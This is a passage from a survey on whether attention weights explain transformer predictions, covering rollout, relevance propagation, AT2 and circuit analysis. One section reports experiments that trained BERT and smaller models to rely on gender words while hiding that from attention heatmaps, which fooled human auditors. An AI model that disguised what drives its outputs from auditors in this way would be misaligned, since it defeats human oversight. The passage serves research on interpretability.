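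That conclusion is too strong. In the basic two-text model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first text's vectors, and the second text affects the output only by setting the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second text from the classifier. The accuracy of about 34 per cent is what guessing among SNLI's three answers would give. The experiment shows that this model cannot work without its attention layer, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the reasons for its answer. Still, it is a good reason not to generalise from film reviews to every use of attention.

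### Training a model to hide what it uses

In the adversarial experiments, researchers wanted attention to be different. A bank with something to hide would want it to be different in a particular way. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

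penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words),

which is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches one.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue, and then forbade attention to gender words such as "she" and "Mr". BERT reached 97.2 per cent accuracy with these words in the text and 95.0 per cent without them. The restriction cut the gender words' share of BERT's attention, averaged over heads, from 13.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 97.2 per cent. An auditor might examine every head instead of the average, so the researchers also trained a version with a penalty on the head that attended most to the forbidden words. The highest share in any head fell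 from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The gap between 97.2 and 95.0 is small, but the results of another task leave little doubt that the models still used the forbidden words. BERT had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers had labelled using the pronouns in the text. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time without the pronouns, and 99.9 per cent of the time when they were present but received almost no attention.

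The smaller models show how this is possible. A recurrent network passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. It still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly when the researchers set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero. A model without an encoder could not pass information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. During training, it had instead made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer, so that even a tiny weight on them had an effect. The trick worked less well on a sentiment task, where the two smaller kinds of model lost much of their accuracy, though BERT did not.

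Pruthi and colleagues then showed the occupation model's heatmaps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66 per cent of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Maps from an adversary built by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because they tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three people are too few to estimate how often an auditor would be fooled. But the manipulated model relied on gender regardless of how the students judged it, so a regulator can't clear a model of using gender by finding no attention on gendered words. The experiment does not show that models trained in the ordinary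 way have misleading attention.

### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so even an accurate heatmap would not show the loan applicant whether "hospital" had helped or hurt her. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead in this way. They removed the part of the input with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rose, the removed part had been evidence against the answer, and they counted this as a violation.

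Raw attention produced violations in 31 per cent of Yelp reviews, 28 per cent of news articles and 40 per cent of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the rates to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. In one review that the model classed as negative, raw attention gave the same kind of score to "good service" as to "horrible garbage". Standard tests of faithfulness missed the problem because they average over many words, and the error was often in the top-ranked word.

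Removing words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone might change its confidence. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an input to reduce this risk, but could not eliminate it.

A mathematical analysis reached a similar conclusion without removing anything. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear final layer. In the case of a single head, its output is

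f = Σ αₜ · r(vₜ), summed over the tokens t,

where αₜ is a token's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector, and r(vₜ) is the number that the final layer computes from that vector. A positive r supports the prediction and a negative r opposes it. A heatmap shows α and leaves out r.

They then worked out what two established explanation methods give for this model. LIME replaces random words with a placeholder many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. They proved that, for long texts in which no word repeats, its score for a word is approximately

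1.5 × [αₜ · r(vₜ) − αᵤ · r(vᵤ)],

where u is the placeholder in the same position. Suppose "hospital" has a weight of 0.6 and an r of −0.5, "missed" has a weight of 0.2 and an r of 2, and the placeholder contributes nothing. "Hospital" then scores −0.45 and "missed" scores 0.60. The heatmap would make "hospital" three times as dark, but the illness counted in the applicant's favour and the missed payment did more to sink her.

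The gradient for a word is also proportional to αₜ, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. But the gradient includes the effect of the final layer and an extra term for how changing the word would redirect attention. Because the formulas are exact or have known errors, poor experimental design can't explain the disagreement. The formulas cover only one layer, with no feed-forward step or residual stream, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that they may not extend to deeper models. Extra layers add processing that the weights omit, so they seem unlikely to make the attention heatmap a better explanation.

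### Why not use attribution methods?

By 2020, researchers were judging attention by how well it matched gradients. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why they didn't simply use the gradients. Most papers in the debate aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, exist for that purpose. Most of these methods follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where each word's vector may already contain information from other words.

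They add that convenience is a poor reason to use attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also cite a 2019 study by Ding, Xu and Koehn, which found that even in machine translation, where attention maps were first showcased, attribution methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

They do not claim that attribution solves the problem. Some methods give unreliable or unintuitive results, and methods that delete words have the same problem with unnatural inputs as the tests above. A score for each word is also an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", because it can't fully show how a deep network combined the words. They accept that attention can still be useful for research on what its heads do, and for users with other aims. They cite a study in which people finished a task faster with highlights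 from attention that had been trained on human annotations. Their argument is persuasive for the developer they have in mind, but the loan applicant needs more than a list of words.

### What carries over to transformers

The finding that attention hardly matters to the output carries over least well to transformers. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, and performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including those with a single input text. Each token in a transformer supplies its own query, so the weights depend on pairs of tokens and don't act like a fixed gate. Attention in individual layers may still be dispensable. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Wen and others showing that transformers trained to recognise balanced brackets could stay highly accurate with almost random attention in one layer.

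Other objections apply better to transformers. Every layer of a transformer does the same mixing of words that made the weights hard to interpret in recurrent networks. BERT could be trained to hide its use of gender words about as well as the recurrent network could. The weights also still have no sign to show whether an input supports or opposes the answer. In LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, the most heavily weighted input worked against the answer about 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying the weights by the gradient helped less in transformers than in simpler models, and Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more common as they added layers.

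These are still small models by current standards. A more recent study, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Rana used 2,500 prompts with one-word answers to study why the model often ignores instructions such as "do not use the word Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when that word was an unlikely answer to begin with, and in 44 per cent when it was a very likely one.

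A natural guess is that the model fails when it attends to "Paris" and neglects "do not". At the point where the model chose its answer, Rana measured how much attention went to each part of the prompt. For prompts with a very likely forbidden answer, the averages over heads and layers were:

| Part of the prompt | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
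| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The instruction cut the forbidden word's probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in the successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in the failures. Rana found that the forbidden word received more attention than "do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so this attention pattern is not a good explanation of the failures.

The difference appeared in what the last six layers added to the residual stream. In the final layer, feed-forward processing raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2. Attention's output differed between the two groups even though its average weights barely did, so a heatmap of those weights would not have shown which prompts were going to fail. To check that the late layers caused the difference, Rana took their internal values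 from a run without the instruction and inserted them into a run with it. In successes this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, while the same swap in early layers had no effect. The experiment covers one model and one kind of instruction, and averaging over heads could hide a few that behave differently.

Developers still present attention as an explanation, sometimes in designs that avoid part of the problem. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts which statutes apply. The system converts each sentence into a vector separately, and each statute has its own attention heads, whose queries come from the statute's text. When the system predicts a statute, it shows the user the sentences with the highest weights as those "most responsible".

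The sentences do not mix before this attention step, so a weight on a sentence vector belongs to that sentence. This resembles the models without an encoder in which Serrano and Smith found attention about as good as gradients. But a statute's text is the same in every case, so its queries are fixed once training ends. For any one statute, the attention is therefore the kind of gate that Vashishth and colleagues described, even though the system compares two texts.

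The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence counts for or against a prediction. In one Indian case that Pawar and colleagues discuss, two bank officers were accused of inserting a false clause into the minutes of a meeting. Section 465 of the penal code, on forgery, is relevant, but Section 467 is not, because it covers only special documents such as wills and receipts. The sentence about the minutes could get a high weight for either section, and a lawyer could not tell from the weight alone whether the system had recognized that minutes are not among the documents Section 467 covers.

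## Computing input importance from attention

Raw attention weights are flawed measures of input importance. A weight in a deep layer applies to a mixture of tokens, leaves out the length of the value vector, and has no sign, so it cannot show whether a token counts for or against the output. The methods below try to correct these problems. Each takes a trained model and one input and returns a score for every token or image patch. Some use only the attention weights, while others trace the whole computation, including attention.

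### Tracing attention back through the layers

By the second layer, the vector at "payments" already contains some information from "Missed", so attention to that vector is partly attention to "Missed". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input.

Attention rollout starts from one matrix per layer, the average over that layer's heads. Each row lists the attention weights that one position gives to all positions. Since every position also keeps its old vector in the residual stream, rollout averages the matrix A with the identity matrix I, in which each position attends only to itself:

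Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

It then multiplies the adjusted matrices together, with later layers on the left. Here is an example with two tokens and two layers:

| Attention | Layer 1, raw | Layer 1, adjusted | Layer 2, raw | Layer 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 to token 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Token 1 to token 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Token 2 to token 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
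| Token 2 to token 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A raw heatmap of layer 2 would show token 1 giving 0.10 to itself and 0.90 to token 2. The first row of Â₂Â₁ gives

- token 1: 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.10 ≈ 0.46
- token 2: 0.55 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.54

so the two tokens turn out to be almost equally important. Multiplying the raw matrices without the identity would have given 0.23 and 0.77. More than half of the correction therefore comes from the assumption that each position keeps exactly half of its old content, which nothing in the model guarantees.

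Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from a position in the top layer to each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, flow gives 0.65 for token 1 and 0.70 for token 2. The scores don't add up to one because the method computes each one separately.

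Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key". They blanked out each word in turn to measure its effect on the prediction, then compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed, had a correlation of 0.69, so rollout and flow roughly recovered the information that mixing had obscured.

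Rollout and flow helped much less in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified sentences by sentiment. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the verb model. The DistilBERT figures come from only 100 sentences, but they suggest that the verb task was unusually favourable.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, which in game theory divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Raw attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values. However, flow divides up a quantity in the attention graph, not the model's prediction, so being a Shapley value does not make it faithful.

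Flow also requires more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow, and *AtMan* (2023) found that flow required too much computation to evaluate on large language models. In models that write from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the start of the text. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to such a model, it reached an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for a method that manipulates attention and measures the change in output.

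Both methods leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as describing how attention propagates, rather than exactly how the model's internal vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts.

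### Measuring what a head passes on

In the earlier example with three tokens, the start marker got the most attention and contributed least. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT. They scored each token by the length of

α · f(x),

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In one head, the length of f(x) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same weight could pass on 13 times as much from one token as from another.

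Vector lengths and attention weights often cancelled each other out. For the marker that separates passages, their rank correlation was −0.69, so BERT tended to attend most to this marker where its vector was short. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" through vector length, which attention heatmaps don't show.

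In a German–English translation system, the new scores matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. They show what a head collects better than the weights do, but they are lengths, so like the weights they have no sign, and each covers only one attention step.

### Sending the decision backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the model's score for one output class, such as "refuse", and divides it among the parts of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the total relevance should stay the same at every layer. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 because "missed" contributed 3, "late" contributed 2 and "hospital" contributed −1. If the neuron receives 8 units of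 relevance, the words receive 6, 4 and −2.

Transformers make this difficult because they constantly add vectors and multiply them together. If the residual stream adds 101 and −100 to get 1, one unit of relevance splits into 101 and −100. The total is right, but the scores are absurdly large. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescaled the two sides so that neither could receive a negative total or more relevance than had arrived. They then combined relevance with rollout in these steps:

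1. Choose a class and send its relevance back to every attention matrix.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight.
3. Multiply relevance by gradient, set negative results to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the layers' matrices together, as in rollout, and read off the row for the position that the classifier uses.

Because the first two steps depend on the class, different classes can have different maps. Mondal and Jagtap describe a picture of two dogs in which rollout highlighted both, while this method highlighted only the one that matched the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that the method also outperformed attention-only methods on image and text benchmarks. But the method sets negative values to zero, which discards evidence against the chosen class. To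 find out whether "hospital" had helped the applicant, the bank would need a second map for "approve".

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) keeps the negative scores and adds rules for the softmax and for the multiplications inside attention. When two quantities are multiplied, such as an attention weight and a value, it splits the relevance equally between them. In practice, AttnLRP needs only one backward pass with modified local rules, according to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026).

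*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) showed that this halving can make an explanation depend on irrelevant details of the code. Suppose a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function and the answer are the same in both cases, but the scores for 2 and 4 are swapped.

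An older variant, CP-LRP, avoids part of the problem by treating the attention weights as constants and sending relevance only through the values. You et al. compared it with AttnLRP on BERT, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). One test, leave-one-out, removed each word separately and recorded the change in the model's score. The other removed words cumulatively, first from most to least important and then in reverse. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves is better.

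| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP (constant attention) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, treating attention as constant more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out, mainly because of the middle and later layers. On IMDB, it made almost no difference. You et al. suspect the softmax rule because it relies on a linear approximation around the current attention scores, and removing a word can change those scores far more than the approximation allows for.

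Oddly, CP-LRP explains the model better than AttnLRP on SST by ignoring part of what the model does. A word may matter because it redirects attention to another word, an effect that leave-one-out counts but CP-LRP ignores. Most likely, AttnLRP's rule for this part of the computation was bad enough on SST that having no rule was better.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also held the attention weights at the values from the actual run, but they credited tokens for setting those weights. On 300 sentences given to GPT-2 small, an early language model, their method, UNPACK, had a deletion gap of 0.085. AttnLRP scored 0.066, CP-LRP 0.049 and a random ranking about zero. CP-LRP therefore did worse than AttnLRP here, although it did better on SST in the leave-one-out test. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't establish which rule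 a developer should use.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish a component's contribution from its causal effect. They used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Components in the first layer received a lot of credit even on control prompts where no name was repeated. Components that earlier intervention experiments had tied to the task received much less credit on the control prompts. A component that contributes to every answer can therefore receive a high score.

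### Filtering attention in image models

Relevance propagation is slower than rollout, and some researchers have instead tried to improve rollout with little extra computation. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue in *There is More to Attention* that averaging over heads lets flat, uninformative maps dilute sharp ones. Their method for image transformers, RFEM, multiplies the attention matrices across layers separately for each head. In each resulting map, it sets a value to 1 if it is at least K standard deviations above the map's mean and to 0 otherwise. It then adds the maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A class-specific version first multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

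The deletion test removes the most important pixels first and measures the model's confidence, with lower scores being better. On photographs of Mexican buildings, rollout scored 0.345, RFEM 0.323, and the class-specific version of RFEM 0.282. On SALICON, a dataset of more crowded scenes, RFEM scored 0.323 and rollout 0.324. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the class-specific version had a deletion gap of 8.33, second to AttnLRP's 8.69, and took about a third as long as AttnLRP per image.

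The maps also matched human gaze better. On the building photographs, the correlation with where people looked was 0.41 for rollout, 0.45 for RFEM and 0.49 for the class-specific version. This is a gain in plausibility, which Ayyar and colleagues count as a goal in its own right.

Two features of the method look arbitrary. It links head 3 of one layer to head 3 of the next, although the numbering of heads has no meaning. The filter also relies on unusually high attention being informative, but attention sinks receive unusually high attention too, and in image transformers they often fall on plain background.

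### Learning which heads to trust

The filter applies one fixed idea of what useful attention looks like. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned from experiments which heads are worth listening to. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), explains a passage written by a language model by scoring the tokens or sentences that came before it:

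score(s) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(s), summed over all heads h.

Here aₕ(s) is head h's attention to source s, averaged over the tokens of the passage, and θₕ is the head's coefficient, which is the same for every input.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each. In each ablation, they randomly hid source tokens, each with a probability of one half, and recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original answer. Training started with equal coefficients and adjusted them until the total score of the remaining tokens tracked this probability as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once, and explaining a new answer requires no ablations.

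They used two measures of quality. The top-k drop is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed (they used k = 5). If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the drop is ln 4, or about 1.39. For the linear datamodeling score, they removed many random sets of sources and computed the rank correlation between the effects predicted from the scores and the actual effects. This also tests the scores of less important sources.

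On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently beat both gradients and a plain average of attention over all heads. It did about as well as a method that needs more compute because it runs many ablations for every example and fits a new linear model to the results. The same was true for tracing a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers back to the reasoning it had written first. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

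AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass (a single run of the model) and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. The per-example method needed at least 32 forward passes for similar quality. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to delete the passages that mattered least to a model's answer, then had the model answer again. Answers to questions that required facts from two passages improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per example.

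Averaging fails because it weights every head equally. Suppose head A gives 0.60 of its attention to the sentence about missed payments and 0.10 to the date at the top of the page. Head B gives 0.05 to that sentence and 0.90 to the date, as it does for almost any text. The averages are 0.325 for the sentence and 0.50 for the date, so the date looks more important. If ablations have shown that head B's attention predicts nothing, its coefficient is close to zero, and the scores become about 0.60 for the sentence and 0.10 for the date.

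Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a football match report. One head attended to the distances of a player's three field goals, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Plain averaging gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token, whereas AT2 highlighted words related to the answer. Raw weights are unreliable, as the 2019 critics argued, but they evidently contain enough information to predict what a model depends on, once experiments have shown which heads to use.

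The scores predict the effect of removing a sentence and do not describe what the model did with it. They also have a serious limitation for a decision such as a loan, because a model computes the attention behind each token before it chooses that token. If the bank's model answers with the single token "refuse", every sentence in the application gets the same score it would have had if the answer were "approve". AT2 could therefore show the applicant that the sentence about the hospital mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the loan.

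### Ablation as the standard of truth

Most of these results rest on removing parts of an input and observing how the output changes. When evidence is redundant, the importance scores depend on how the researcher removes it. Suppose two sentences in the application both mention missed payments, and the model refuses with a probability of 0.9 if it sees at least one of them and 0.1 if it sees neither. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero, because the other sentence is still in the input. If each sentence is instead hidden at random half of the time, as in AT2's training, the average probability of refusal is 0.9 when a given sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so a linear model gives each sentence a score of 0.4. Both scores correctly measure the effects of the removals used to compute them.

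The table of BERT results above probably shows the same problem. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking produced a deletion gap of 3.14, less than half the gaps for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing one word at a time misses much of what matters. Close agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a doubtful goal for long texts.

Studies also remove words in different ways, which create different unnatural inputs. Abnar and Zuidema replaced a word with a symbol for unknown words, You and colleagues hid it from attention, and Chen and colleagues set its vector to zero. The model may react differently to each, which makes scores from separate studies hard to compare.

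A method can also do very well on a deletion test without separating evidence for a decision from evidence against it, which is the property relevance propagation was meant to add. In the GPT-2 experiment, an older method called Information Flow Routes had a deletion gap of 0.084, almost the same as UNPACK's 0.085. Yet the scores from Information Flow Routes are never negative and do not depend on which output token they are supposed to explain.

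The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because AT2 learns from ablations and both of its quality measures use ablations. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues say it is, but it can't show that those effects were the right thing to predict.

Because of these problems, Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, prefers agreement with people as the standard. Mihaila trained a small network to predict, from the attention in BERT's last layer, which words people would mark as the reasons for a label. On tasks it was not trained on, the network matched human choices better than 13 existing methods. For hate speech, its F1 score was 0.473, while the best existing method scored 0.396.

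The approach resembles AT2, but it learns from human judgement instead of the model's behaviour, so it optimises for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Ablations, though imperfect, are still better for checking a model because they at least depend on the model's own output.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method builds in assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that researchers should report these with the scores. For the two sentences about missed payments, a bank would have to tell the applicant whether it removed them one at a time or together.

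## Explaining why an attention head looks where it does

AT2 can identify the heads whose attention predicts what a model depends on, but it can't explain why one of those heads attended to the sentence about missed payments. Sometimes that explanation is most of what we want. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the options. A heatmap shows which option the model attended to, but not how it arrived at that option, which is the interesting part of the computation.

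### Where a head attends and what it passes on

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divided the attention head into two parts. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what it passes on. A head computes queries and keys with two separate matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only their product affects the attention score. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at two positions, then, leaving out the division by √d,

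score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K.

The value matrix and the head's output matrix likewise combine into W_OV = W_O W_V. If position i attends to position j with weight A, the head adds A · W_OV xⱼ to the residual stream at i.

Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model twice to show that the two parts can be studied separately. The first run records the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed. In a simplified model with only attention layers, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can calculate exactly what each token contributed. This calculation doesn't explain the attention weights themselves, which requires studying the query-key circuit.

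In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could read both circuits directly from the parameters, and this explained some odd mistakes. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the output-value circuit acts only on "keep", whichever word attended to it. The researchers often found such errors. Even in such a small model, though, the full output-value table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

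### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood circuit with more than one head is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the loan applicant writes "Missed payments" near the top of her page and "Missed" again further down. The circuit makes "payments" a likely next word in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about "Missed" into the position of "payments".
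2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Missed". The query matches keys at positions that come just after an earlier "Missed", so the head attends to "payments".
3. The head's output-value circuit copies "payments" and raises its probability as the next word.

If the word has not occurred before, the head attends to the start marker and adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times. This text had no grammar or meaning for a head to use, but the induction heads still attended where the theory predicted.

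An induction head's attention map shows which earlier word the head copied, but it is misleading about why. The head attended to "payments" because of the word before it. A head in an earlier layer had stored information about that word at the position of "payments", and the induction head's map doesn't show this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The researchers studied 34 transformers during training and carried out more than 50,000 head ablations. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. The ablations gave causal evidence in small models, but the researchers described the evidence for large models as mostly correlational.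 Crosbie and Shutova later removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 per cent, to nearly the level of guessing. This shows that the larger models need the heads for such tasks, but not that the heads account for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

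The three-step account is also too simple, even for a small model. The Alignment Forum post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it by replacing internal values that the account treats as irrelevant with values from other texts. The three-step account explained 35 per cent of the loss, a measure of prediction error, while a somewhat more general account explained 89 per cent. Information also reached the induction heads by several routes besides the previous-token head.

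### Removing heads

Head ablation tests whether a model needs a head, whatever its attention map looks like. Kadem and Zheng trace the method to two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the ones that mattered. Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate that training could close and added a penalty for using more heads. In both studies, the models could lose most of their heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

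A head's output may never be exactly zero in normal operation, so some later studies replace it with the head's average output. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) applied adjustable gates to Llama 3 models and classified heads as facilitating, irrelevant or interfering for a given task, where an interfering head makes the answer worse when active.

Ablation can make a useful head look useless if another head does the same job, just as each of the two sentences about missed payments looked unimportant when removed alone. Other heads can also compensate for a missing one. In one experiment in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads in an Anthropic model to change its output. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention, they needed fewer than half as many alterations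 to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

A single function can also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attention layer using features that could each combine several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network typically needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the researchers found the features harder to interpret. Asking what one head does may therefore be the wrong question, and Anthropic's researchers later investigated which features produced a head's attention score.

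### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. Each feature is a direction in the vector space, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is most active. A vector then becomes

x = Σ aₘ fₘ + bias + error,

where fₘ is the direction of feature m, aₘ is its strength, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Substituting such a sum for both vectors in the attention score gives

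score = Σ aₘ bₙ · (fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ) + terms that involve the bias or the error,

where a and b are the strengths at the query and key positions and the sum covers every pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution.

Suppose a head in the bank's model attends from the position where the model makes its decision to the word "Missed". With two invented features at each position, the calculation might look like this:

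| Feature at the decision | Feature at "Missed" | Strengths | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decision | Late payment | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Credit decision | Start of sentence | 2 and 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Formal letter | Late payment | 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal letter | Start of sentence | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pairs add up to 2.9. If the bias and error terms add 0.3, the score is 3.2, and almost all of it comes from the match between "credit decision" and "late payment".

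This fills a gap in attribution graphs, an earlier Anthropic method that represents a model's computation on one prompt as a network of features, with arrows for their influence on one another. Those graphs held the attention weights fixed, so if the model answered "B", the graph might show only that a feature for "B" on that option had led to the answer "B". To connect the graphs to attention, Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow. A head's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by how strongly its output-value circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one. They used autoencoders at every layer, because the number of routes through the heads would otherwise grow exponentially with the distance between two features. The drawback is that the influences passing through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may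 hold only for the prompt in question.

#### Aunt Sally

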